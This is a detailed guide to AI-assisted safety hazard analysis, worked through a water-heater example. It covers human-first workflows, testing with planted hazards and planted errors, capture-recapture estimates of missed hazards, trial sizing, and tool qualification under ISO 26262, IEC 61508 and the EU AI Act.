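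The analyst asks whether applying the enable signal for too long could make the outgoing water hotter than 90 °C. The assistant wrongly answers no, reasoning that the thermometer will report the rise and the controller will stop the signal at the setpoint. This accurately describes how the heater should work, but she asked about a controller that does not stop. If she accepted the answer, she would delete UCA-1. She notices that the answer conflicts with her own verdict because she had already reached one.

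**An answer that exposes an unstated assumption.** She asks again, telling the assistant to assume that the controller keeps sending the signal whatever the thermometer reports, and to describe all the conditions in which the water would get too hot. Diemert and Weber suggest open questions like this because a yes-or-no question may produce only one cause. An open question may also lead the assistant to list false causes, but those do less harm than omissions.

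The assistant gives two conditions. One is a supply at 60 °C, which she knew about, and the other is that nobody is drawing water, so the same water stays in the tank and keeps heating. She is about to mark the second condition wrong, because her description allows a rise of only 35 degrees, but then realises that this figure assumes a steady flow. Her statement that water leaves as fast as it enters is also true when both rates are zero. If a tankful normally passes through in an hour, standing water gains about 35 degrees every hour. Water at 40 °C would then pass 90 °C in less than an hour and a half, and the first person to open the tap in the morning could be scalded.

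Diemert and Weber expected some apparently incorrect answers to be useful because they reveal ambiguities and unstated assumptions in the description. The analyst corrects her description and repeats the six questions.

She then merges the two lists, shows the result to the assistant and asks what is missing. The assistant suggests that after a power cut, the controller might restart and send the enable signal before it receives a new temperature reading. Neither list mentioned restarts. The same kind of gap appears in *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, an undated paper about a household smoke alarm, where the return of power does not prove that the alarm can detect smoke again.

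The analyst has to merge entries by meaning, because two people or models rarely phrase the same hazard alike. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* first compared analyses by their identifiers, and found total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words still gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning, although matching by meaning may count some false matches. Identical wording in two supposedly independent lists is therefore suspicious. It may mean that her list got into the assistant's conversation, or that she copied from its answers.

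Another warning sign is a correction that changes only a few words. In Thomas's satellite session in 2024, ChatGPT usually made the smallest change that satisfied a request and left related mistakes alone. It could list the common errors from the handbook and then wrongly claim to have avoided them. Newer models may respond better, but if a second correction still misses the point, the analyst can write the entry faster herself.

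### Step 4: Accept, change or reject each suggestion, with a reason

The analyst decides on each suggestion and gives a reason that refers to the design. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* proposes four checks: whether the components exist, whether the system can reach the state, whether the chain of control is present, and whether the action violates a safety constraint.

| Suggestion | Decision | Reason |
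|---|---|---|
| Keeping the signal on cannot overheat the water | Rejected | The thermometer helps only if the controller acts on the reading |
| Standing water overheats when nobody draws any | Accepted | Nothing in the design guarantees a minimum flow or turns the heater off without one |
| The controller restarts and heats before it has a reading | Changed | The missing reading is a cause of UCA-2, so the entry moves to the list of causes |
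| The pressure relief valve sticks shut | Changed | The drawing has no relief valve, so the analyst asks the designer what would release the pressure if standing water boiled |

The last row shows why the analyst should not apply the checks mechanically. The suggestion fails the first check because the valve does not exist, but having no valve could be more dangerous than having a faulty one. So she adds a second hazard, H-2, in which the pressure in the tank exceeds what the tank can withstand.

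Near-total acceptance of the AI's suggestions is the best-known warning sign at this step. Fujiwara, Banno and Okada (2026), in *Prototype of a Generative AI-Based Analogy Application for Human Error Case Analysis*, measure the share of the AI's output that the analyst revises, adds to or rejects, and aim for 30% to 60%. They offer no evidence that analyses within this range are better. The right share depends on how good the suggestions are, and an analyst could reach 30% with trivial edits such as changing commas. A share outside the range is still a useful reason to reread a sample of decisions. The upper limit also covers unwarranted rejection, which Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn against along with over-reliance.

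The reasons are more informative than the rate. "Plausible" or "not relevant" could be written beside any entry, and a reason copied from the assistant's answer adds no independent judgement. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, makes the same point about nuclear safety reviews, where a record that only reproduces the AI's reasoning looks like a review but is not one.

Large batches make this worse. Thomas applied STPA to the person supervising ChatGPT and identified accepting wrong or incomplete results as an unsafe control action. One possible cause is too much output, which can lead the supervisor to take shortcuts, such as scanning for familiar human mistakes and then for anything else obviously wrong. ChatGPT may make unfamiliar mistakes that such a scan could miss. The analyst should therefore judge each answer before asking the next question.

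### Step 5: Search where neither list has anything

The analyst now draws a grid with the guide phrases down the side and the hazards across the top. She makes one copy for each operating situation, such as normal use, standby, restart and maintenance, and marks in each filled cell whether she or the assistant supplied the entry. She then works through the empty cells without the assistant.

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* automates part of this. It creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or justify marking it "not applicable", which prevents skipped combinations. But the model writes the hazards and the control structure freely beforehand, so there is no slot for a hazard or controller it left out.

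On the heater, both lists dismiss the "not given" row because the water stays cold, which is a good reason as far as H-1 and H-2 are concerned. For each dismissed cell, the analyst asks who could be hurt if the situation lasted a week. She calls a maintenance engineer who looks after similar heaters, and he mentions that he flushes lukewarm tanks because of *Legionella*. She adds H-3, lukewarm water standing long enough for the bacteria to multiply, and a new entry:

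*UCA-3: The controller does not send the enable signal while the water in the tank is lukewarm [H-3].*

A cell left empty in both lists may still need an entry, though analysts may be tempted to assume it doesn't. Stein warns that people who have used a reliable system for months may start to believe there is no problem whenever the system doesn't report one. If analysts have made this assumption, the record will show no time spent on the step, or a column of identical "not applicable" reasons written within a few minutes.

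### Step 6: Give the merged list to a second person

The reviewer reads the diagram and description and writes down a few hazards before opening the merged list. In the example, she immediately asks why the limit is 90 °C, since water at 60 °C can cause a serious burn within seconds. The analyst and the assistant had both taken the figure from the description without questioning it. Keeping the whole tank cool enough to prevent burns would encourage *Legionella* to grow, so the designers decide to store the water hot and mix it with cold water before it reaches the tap.

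Adding a reviewer does not automatically help. Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each member may assume that someone else has checked. Related research found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, while following a procedure did not give the same protection. It is therefore better to ask the reviewer to rework and sign for specific items, such as three rejected suggestions and three empty cells. If all her comments concern spelling and layout, she has probably only proofread the analysis.

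She should also check that the work behind the tables was done. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded analysis that a talented team had carried out. The auditors compared the analysis with SAE J3307, a standard for STPA, and found that it did not address 57 of the 70 items and fully met none. The standard only appeared in March 2025, which partly excuses the team, but they had used STPA's terminology without doing most of the activities the standard requires. An assistant makes that terminology very easy to produce.

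Thomas and Young trace the failure to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviews. They recommend periodic reviews during the project. On a larger system, the reviewer should see the description right after step 2, while correcting a wrong temperature limit still takes only a minute.

### Tools built for this work

The closest equivalent to human-first work is a fault tree tool by Shentu and Trapp (2025). The analyst builds the tree, and the model only suggests further causes for events already in it. Shentu and Trapp demonstrated the tool on a car's lane-keeping system. Siddique points out that such a tool may be limited by how the analyst has divided up the problem, so it is more likely to extend a branch than to reveal a missing one.

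In most of the other tools, the model writes a proposal and the engineer checks it. In *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment*, Hillen, Helten and Reich (2024) wanted engineers to stay involved in every decision about a car's hazards. Fraunhofer IESE's *LLM-Human Co-Engineering to increase efficiency of Safety Engineering Processes (HARA)* describes the resulting tool, LASAR. The model sorts a catalogue of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and engineers check that it has not excluded anything important. For each remaining situation, the model proposes ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, with reasons and examples, and the engineer approves or changes the ratings.

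Hillen and colleagues report a case study in which engineers benefited from LASAR's proposals and reasoning. Fraunhofer IESE adds that engineers felt more confident in the quality of the analysis, but it gives no figures, and confidence is weak evidence of quality. To avoid anchoring on the proposals, engineers could record their own ratings before opening them.

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a more structured approach, used in the tool AS-PHALT. The engineer supplies a short description of the system, and the model uses it to derive requirements for what the system should do. The engineer corrects these requirements before the model proposes hazards, then removes duplicate and irrelevant hazards before the model proposes risk ratings. Correcting the requirements first is a good safeguard against errors like the missing flow condition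 in the water heater's description.

Fraunhofer IKS evaluated the approach on a limited case of people and machines working together in manufacturing. The hazards were better and more clearly structured than those from an ordinary language model, and the work took experts less effort than traditional workshops. But the list was less complete than one made by experts alone. Kreutz, Drabek and Beck, who built an earlier prototype at the same institute, hoped in *Mind the Economic Safety Gap* that such a tool could reduce reliance on individual expertise, but this result counts against that.

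It is easier to show that users accept an assistant than that the resulting hazard analysis is complete. In *Potential Benefits of Artificial Intelligence for the Analysis of Occupational Safety Risks*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), 28 experts tried an assistant for workplace risk assessments that drew its answers from a database of German regulations. They accepted it as a competent "sparring partner". BAuA counts the shift from writing content to verifying proposals as a benefit. Siddique expects the same shift to make analysts search less for missing hazards, and the experts' approval does not show whether this happened.

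The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* blocks the PDF and email versions of an analysis that has unresolved errors, unless the engineer writes down a reason for overriding the block. It also instructs the model to prompt users to review and challenge the output. On 20 adversarial test prompts, this instruction and the tool's other behavioural rules together raised the mean safety score of the model's answers from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The test did not measure whether engineers challenged the output more often.

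Fujiwara and colleagues designed PromptWeave, a set of prompts for analysing past accidents, to support the analyst's own reasoning. The prompts direct ChatGPT-5.2 to examine the people and tasks involved, then the equipment and rules, then the organisation. It must consider ten categories of cause and explain how the situation arose, what made it worse and how it surfaced. The prompts also ban terms such as "carelessness" and "lack of attention", which tend to end an investigation too early.

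The researchers compared PromptWeave with a single plain prompt on 121 industrial accidents from a Japanese database. Six safety practitioners from railways, manufacturing and healthcare scored all the results.

| Median score | Plain prompt | PromptWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' causes included | 40% | 100% |
| Countermeasures that go beyond warnings to change behaviour | 32% | 84% |
| Output that the analyst changed, added to or rejected | 68% | 43% |

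PromptWeave also got the maximum score on five other measures in every case. Some of these measures score features that the prompts require, such as the number of layers of explanation and an even spread across the ten categories, so a perfect score partly shows that ChatGPT followed its instructions. The study had no group of analysts working without AI, so it is weak evidence that PromptWeave improves people's own thinking. Fujiwara and colleagues warn that such strong guidance could lock analysts into one way of seeing an accident.

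The ban on blaming words is worth borrowing anyway. If an analyst is not allowed to write "installer error" as the cause of a misplaced thermometer, she has to ask why the drawing allowed two positions and why nobody tested the water at the tap.

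## Testing an assisted workflow when the full list of hazards is unknown

An assisted analysis often produces a longer list of hazards than an unassisted one, but a longer list is poor evidence that fewer hazards were missed. To compare the two workflows, a team needs to know what each one misses, and it has no complete list to check against. It can get part of the answer by planting hazards in the system description, planting errors in the assistant's output, asking a panel of experts, or estimating the number of missed hazards from the overlap between two independent lists.

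### Planting hazards in the system description

The most direct test for omissions is to plant hazards in the design. Someone who will not take part in the analysis edits a copy of the design documents to add hazards only they know about. For the water heater, they could add a maintenance mode in which the controller ignores the thermometer. The score is the share of planted hazards that reach the final list.

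Planted items are more realistic if they come from real mistakes. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues needed documents with a known number of defects for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001). According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), they had professionals inspect four requirements documents, each containing 15 to 29 reintroduced defects. People had made these defects while writing the documents or found them later in development. A safety team can similarly plant hazards taken from incidents in similar systems.

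Suppose an analyst lists 30 of the system's own hazards and 6 of 8 planted ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, her estimated detection rate is 75%, and the system has an estimated 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 hazards of its own. But with only eight planted hazards, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%, so the total could be between 31 and 86. Planting hazards is therefore better for comparing two workflows on the same hazards than for estimating how many remain.

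### Planting errors in the assistant's output

Planting hazards does not test whether analysts notice the assistant's mistakes. A test of that should include both omissions and wrong advice. For example, the tester might delete a correct entry from the assistant's list, change another to "not hazardous" and lower a severity rating.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI that grades teaching videos. Twelve experts scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. They later discarded 8 of the 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or nobody could verify the error from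 the video alone.

The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26 errors. An error counted as caught if they rated their agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off, so a test that uses only large errors will overstate how well checking works.

The experts changed their own scores only 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. With planted errors, this was mostly harmless because they had already recorded their own scores and could keep them, but it also meant that they made little use of the AI's good advice. In a workflow that starts from the assistant's draft, doing nothing keeps the assistant's entry, so an error that the analyst notices but does not correct stays in the analysis. The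 tester should therefore record both whether the analyst doubted the entry and what the final list contains.

### Asking a panel of experts

A panel of experts can judge hazards that nobody planted for the test. Each expert first lists hazards alone. The panel then judges the entries from both workflows, rewritten in one format so that the experts can't tell which came from an assistant. The experts should not mark an entry wrong just because it is missing from their own lists.

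Experts often disagree, especially about severity. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing for the same British defence contract. The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Some of the differences were justified, for example because one design used more toxic materials.

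If experts disagree about a fact, such as where the thermometer is, someone can check. If they disagree about a judgement, the team should keep all the ratings and calculate the result under several rules, for example counting only the hazards that every expert accepts, then those that most accept, then those that at least one accepts. Dong and colleagues similarly measured experts' error against several sets of reference scores. After the experts saw the AI's output, their average error fell by 0.14 points against scores set by a researcher who had also read the AI's comments, and by 0.05 to 0.10 against four sets based only on the experts' unaided scores. If the choice of rule changes which workflow does better, the panel has not settled the question.

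A unanimous panel can also be wrong. All 12 experts accepted a video's explanation of cell division that put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, but the AI caught the mistake. One expert had commented that they did not know enough biology to judge the explanation. A single piece of evidence from the design should therefore outweigh a panel's vote.

### Estimating missed hazards from two lists

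Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. The same reasoning works for two independent lists of hazards:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of hazards on both. Suppose the analyst finds 30 hazards and the assistant, in a separate conversation, finds 24, with 18 in common. Her list contains 18 of the assistant's 24, which suggests that she finds 75% of all hazards. The estimate is therefore 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so an estimated 4 are on neither list.

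El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and software defects, with 1,000 inspections of each. The most useful formula for deciding whether to inspect again was a version by Chapman that corrects for small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

This gives 39.8 in the example, almost the same answer. But the standard error is about 2.8 hazards, so even if every assumption holds, the number missing could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nine. Other researchers doubt that two lists are enough, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors.

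The result also depends on how strictly the reviewer matches entries. Accepting only 15 matches instead of 18 raises the estimate to 48 hazards, with 9 missing, while accepting 21 lowers it to 34, with about 1 missing. In the defence project, one contractor listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals separately, where the other had a single entry for human error. The reviewer has to set a rule for such cases before calculating anything. One option is to match by controller, command and type of unsafe control action, the slots that *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses to generate entries.

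The team should remove false hazards first, because they rarely appear on both lists and so inflate the estimate. If three of the assistant's six unmatched entries are false, the corrected estimate is 35 hazards, with 2 missing from both lists.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that finding a hazard on one list does not make it more likely to be on the other. In practice, some hazards are easier for everyone to find than others. In the invented system below, the analyst and the assistant search independently within the easy group and within the hard group, and their totals are the same as in the example.

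| | Hazards | Analyst finds | Assistant finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 24 | 21 | 16.8 | 1.8 |
| Hard | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| **All** | **45** | **30** | **24** | **18** | **9** |

The team sees only the totals 30, 24 and 18, and concludes that 4 hazards are missing when the real number is 9. The error could be much larger. If the design documents do not mention that people will drink or shower in the water, both lists may omit *Legionella*, and ten more hazards missed for the same reason would not change the estimate.

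Studies of software inspection show the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. They correct for this with a factor based on experience, which a team new to assisted analysis will not have. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, offers a version of the method for inspectors whose findings are correlated.

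The defence project shows how reassuring the method can look. Midway through, the two contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards for the basic system, with 22 in common, so together they had found 56 of an estimated 67.5. By the end they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common, so they had found 46 of an estimated 46.9. Caseley and colleagues think the change may be because the contractors' work had matured. But a different auditor matched the entries the second time, which may also have affected the overlap. Both contractors also used HAZOP and checklists on the same requirements, so both could have missed any hazard that those sources left out.

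The same caution applies to a claim by the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy. It reports that when it had pairs of equally expert teams carry out HAZOPs of the same plants, each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If their misses were independent, both teams would miss only one scenario in 400, but two similar teams using the same method probably overlook many of the same scenarios.

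Overlap is also a poor way to compare an assisted workflow with an unassisted one. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) found that people searching a computer network for security weaknesses tended to follow similar paths when they used the same model. If a shared assistant also makes analysts' lists of hazards more alike, the formula will give a lower estimate of missing hazards even if the analysts have found nothing new. A low estimate is therefore a weak reason to stop searching, although a high one is still a good reason to continue.

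### Finding out where checking fails

The four methods can show that analysts miss things, but the team also needs to know why. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed 36 people as they checked code written by an AI agent. In 71 cases, the code passed a required test but contained a hidden defect. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

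The table shows how many cases reached each stage, with an equivalent from the water heater.

| Stage | Cases | Equivalent for a false entry about the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| The code contained a hidden defect | 71 | The assistant writes that the thermometer is at the outlet |
| The person checked something beyond the required test | 65 | The analyst rereads the entry or asks the assistant to check it |
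| The person checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | She asks where the thermometer really is |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | She opens a drawing that shows it inside the tank |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 | She notices that the drawing contradicts the entry |
| The person fixed it | 26 | She corrects the entry and the scenarios that depend on it |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71. Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks were too general to expose the defect. Telling participants to check more would probably have helped little, because they needed to ask what could be wrong with this particular piece of code.

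Logs record which documents an analyst opened, in what order and for how long. Researchers could also use them to test Siddique's guess about how much of a reviewer's effort goes into checking a draft. But counting clicks can be misleading. People who fixed a defect spent longer on the task than those who didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and went without typing for more of that time (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

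**Think-aloud sessions**, in which analysts say what they are thinking as they work, can fill in what a log leaves out. In five of the 71 cases, the person produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant. If an analyst did the same, the log would show only that she had opened the right drawing. Talking may make people slower or more careful, so the team should hold these sessions with a few analysts whose results do not count towards the comparison.

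Interviews help to explain what people took as proof. One participant assumed the code was correct because both the tests and the required check had passed. Another noticed that the supplied example did not cover one of the requirements, tested that requirement and found the defect. It is best to show analysts what they missed before asking about it, since they may not know that anything went wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases in which people failed to fix the defect, they had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

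After the researchers showed participants their results halfway through, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. This is encouraging for training but a problem for testing, because one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. A tester should keep planted errors rare and reveal nothing until the end.

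### A trial with working analysts

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which practising safety engineers carried out hazard analyses with and without a language model. The closest design comes from computer security. Yu and colleagues matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of testing networks for weaknesses, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with a model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Two experts independently scored the severity of each valid finding, and a third helped settle disagreements.

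The group using the model reported more valid findings on more machines, but also tested machines outside the authorised scope much more often. The highest-scoring participant worked without the model. The study's catalogue of 128 findings includes only weaknesses found by a participant or by the model working alone, so it leaves out any that everyone missed. A trial of hazard analysis could use most of this design and add planted hazards.

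| Part of the trial | Proposal |
|---|---|
| People | Practising analysts, paired by experience in hazard analysis and then by experience with assistants |
| Conditions | The company's present method, or the first five steps of the assisted procedure, with no second reviewer in either |
| Assignment | A random draw within each pair |
| First task | Six hours to analyse an unpublished system with eight planted hazards |
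| Second task | Two hours to judge whether each of 60 commands could lead to a hazard; the assistant's answer is wrong for ten of them |
| Main outcome | Share of the planted hazards on the final list |
| Other outcomes | Catch rate on the ten wrong answers, accuracy on the other 50, false hazards, and real hazards that the panel accepts |

Both groups judge the same 60 commands, but only the assisted group sees the assistant's answers. The time limits include time spent writing prompts and reading replies. If the company plans to shorten its schedule once analysts have an assistant, the assisted group should get the shorter schedule, because that is the workflow the company will use.

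Each analyst works in only one condition, because someone who has spent six hours on one system is likely to remember its hazards. Having the same people review the same cases in both conditions works for a large set of images. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists did this with and without AI, four weeks apart.

The team should also record whether a person or the assistant found each hazard first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for measuring what people and AI detect between them, and how much their errors overlap, because an assistant that finds few hazards can still help if they are the ones people miss.

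Small differences in data handling can reverse a result. Shi and colleagues initially had about seven unaided answers per question on one dataset but only about three aided ones. Since they scored the most common answer to each question, the larger groups made unaided work look more accurate, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, their software silently discarded 26% of unaided answers because of their format, but almost none from people who worked with subtasks. A trial should use the same group sizes and answer format in both conditions and count the discarded answers.

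### How many analysts the trial needs

Suppose that analysts catch 37% of the assistant's errors when working alone and 21% with its help, the approximate rates that Shi and colleagues found with candidate answers. The number of independent judgements needed in each condition, on items the assistant gets wrong, is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist. The result is 7.85 × (0.233 + 0.166) ÷ 0.0256 = 122, or about 120.

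Natural errors are usually too rare to provide this many, but planting errors solves the problem. In the pathology trial, the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, so the whole trial produced barely enough errors for one condition.

The judgements are independent only if each comes from a different analyst. A careful analyst tends to catch more errors than a hurried one, so ten judgements from one person carry less information than ten from different people. To allow for this, the team multiplies the number of judgements by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of judgements per analyst and ρ is how similar one person's judgements are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table uses an assumed ρ of 0.1, which a pilot study should check.

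| Wrong answers judged by each analyst | Judgements needed per condition | Analysts needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 122 |
| 5 | 171 | 35 |
| 10 | 232 | 24 |
| 20 | 354 | 18 |

If ρ is 0.2 and each analyst judges ten wrong answers, the test needs 342 judgements from 35 analysts. Giving each analyst more items reduces the number of analysts needed, but with diminishing returns. The result also depends on which errors are planted. In the coding study, people fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so a result based on a few planted errors may not hold for others.

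Even 24 analysts per condition may be too few. The rates of 37% and 21% are for the most common answer among three raters. Individual raters' accuracy on the model's errors fell by less, an average of 12.6 points. Detecting a fall of that size from 37% would require about 206 independent judgements per condition, or 40 analysts judging ten wrong answers each.

The main outcome needs a separate sample-size calculation. If analysts find 60% of the planted hazards with one workflow and 75% with the other, the same formulas give 32 analysts per condition, each searching for eight hazards. Forty pairs would therefore be enough for both outcomes, which is twice as many pairs as in the security study. Few companies can spare 80 analysts for a day, but several could use the same documents with planted hazards and pool their results.

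## Approving an assisted analysis and keeping analysts competent

An assessor who is independent of the team that built a system decides whether its safety analysis is good enough for certification. Suppose an assessor receives the finished table for the water heater, with three unsafe control actions, each linked to a hazard and a requirement. The analyst may have spent two days looking for unsafe control actions before opening the assistant. Or the assistant may have written all three entries in a minute, and the analyst may have corrected only the spelling. Siddique points out that the two tables can look identical.

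The assessor can check each entry against the design, but that doesn't reveal whether anyone looked for hazards beyond those listed. To find out, he has to examine how the team did the work.

### Three questions and the records that answer them

Siddique proposes that assessors ask which working arrangement the team used for each activity, whether the assistant was capable enough for that arrangement, and where each claim came from. A team that follows the six steps described earlier will already have most of the records it needs to answer these questions.

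| Question | Records | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked first? | The analyst's own list, saved with a date, and a log of every request to the assistant | Whether the list is older than the first request about the same activity |
| Was the assistant good enough? | Test results on comparable tasks, including planted hazards, with the model version and instructions | Whether the project used the same version and instructions |
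| Where did each claim come from? | A source for every entry (analyst, assistant, both or someone else), plus each decision and its reason | Whether a sample of entries can be traced back, and whether the reasons refer to the design |

The dates are only partial evidence, because a log records what passed through the company's software and an analyst could have used another assistant on her phone. The assessor can also ask her to explain a few of the cells she dismissed. An analyst who did the search herself can say why withholding heat seemed harmless until the maintenance engineer mentioned *Legionella*.

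Capability matters most for activities in which the assistant went first, and Siddique wants the team to justify letting it do so explicitly. The assessor needs results from the activity in question, such as the share of planted hazards the assistant found in a similar system. Siddique's threshold formula doesn't help, because its inputs are assumptions, and the supplier's general benchmark scores are only slightly more useful.

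Siddique argues that if the assistant wrote most entries and people only edited them, the analysis is limited by what the assistant can find. In the water heater example, the analyst, the assistant, a maintenance engineer and the reviewer all contributed. If all the entries in a much larger system's table came from the assistant, the assessor has good reason to ask for a separate search.

### How standards qualify software tools

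Safety standards already cover the software that engineers use during development, because a faulty tool can put an error into a product. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, teams judge each use of a tool in two ways. *Tool impact* is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. *Tool error detection* is how confident the team can be that it will prevent or catch the resulting wrong output.

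If a malfunction could not have such an impact, or the team is highly confident of catching it, the tool gets the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1, and needs no qualification. Medium confidence leads to TCL2 and low confidence to TCL3. At either of these levels, the team has to qualify the tool, for example by testing it or by showing that its makers followed a safety standard.

With an assistant, the result depends almost entirely on error detection. A team that claims high confidence in it could avoid qualification, so an assessor should accept the claim only if the team can show how many planted errors and planted hazards its own analysts caught. A statement that an experienced analyst reviews every entry is not enough, because Shi and colleagues' raters missed most of the model's errors when they had its help.

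IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sorts tools into classes by how they could affect the program that runs in the product, and its Part 3 sets the requirements for each class.

| Class | Effect on the program | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that contributes to it | Text editor |
| T2 | Can fail to reveal an error but cannot create one | Test software |
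| T3 | Produces output that contributes to it, directly or indirectly | Compiler |

Teams must assess how T2 and T3 tools could fail, and for T3 they also need evidence that the tool meets its specification. An assistant that drafts hazard tables writes no code, so a team could plausibly class it as T1, which carries the fewest duties. But if the assistant leaves out *Legionella* and nobody notices, the controller's program will have no rule for keeping the water hot. If that omission counts as an indirect contribution to the code, the assistant is T3. The team would then struggle to produce the required evidence, because nobody can specify the complete list of hazards that a correct assistant would write.

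### Standards still in preparation

ISO and IEC are preparing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, that covers such tools. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of Germany's standards body, it will set requirements both for using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions and for AI inside those functions. Siddique cited it as a committee draft in March 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, still listed ISO 22440 in June as a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

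Siddique objects that the appendix treats an AI's output as either correct or incorrect, then addresses whether people can catch the errors. A plausible but incomplete hazard list would not count as a malfunction, although it may stop a reviewer from finding the missing hazards. The appendix's wording could change before publication. Its published forerunner, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also covers AI used in design, but as a technical report it describes methods and does not set requirements.

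iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of a more practical draft, an April 2026 amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The amendment notes that AI can appear in tools of all three classes. For cloud tools that change over time, it advises teams to record the versions of models, data and outside services, and to consider keeping local copies in case the supplier withdraws the tool. It adds no new technical requirements, but an assessor in any industry could ask for these records.

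### Approving the tool or the whole workflow

Siddique wants standards to qualify the workflow, meaning who does what, in what order and with how much time. Even an assistant that passes every test can narrow an analyst's search if she reads its draft first, and certifying only the software doesn't establish whether she did.

This argument is persuasive for open-ended searches, but ISO 26262 already covers part of the workflow, because it has teams classify a tool for a particular use and take account of the checks around it. The weakness is that a team can list human review as a safeguard without measuring how well it works.

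There are also good reasons to keep qualifying the tool. Its capability matters as well as the order of the work, even in Siddique's own formulas, and rearranging the work will not fix software that fails to log requests. Tool qualification is easier to share, because a supplier can test one version for many customers, while each company has to test its own workflow. There is no established test for Siddique's measures of how a draft narrows a search, so an assessor could not yet pass or fail a workflow on them.

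The most workable approval covers a named workflow with a named version of the assistant. Supplier tests can support claims about logging, version control and accuracy on closed questions, and the company's own trials with planted hazards can support claims about its analysts. The company should retest whatever is affected by a new model, a new order of work or a shorter schedule.

### Which systems Article 14 covers

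Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to keep in mind that people may follow the output without thinking or depend on it too heavily, which the Act calls automation bias.

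These duties apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late, with only one, on quality management, published by October 2026.

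An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Such a component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Assisting users or making work more efficient is not enough to qualify. Systems whose failure would endanger people still count, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

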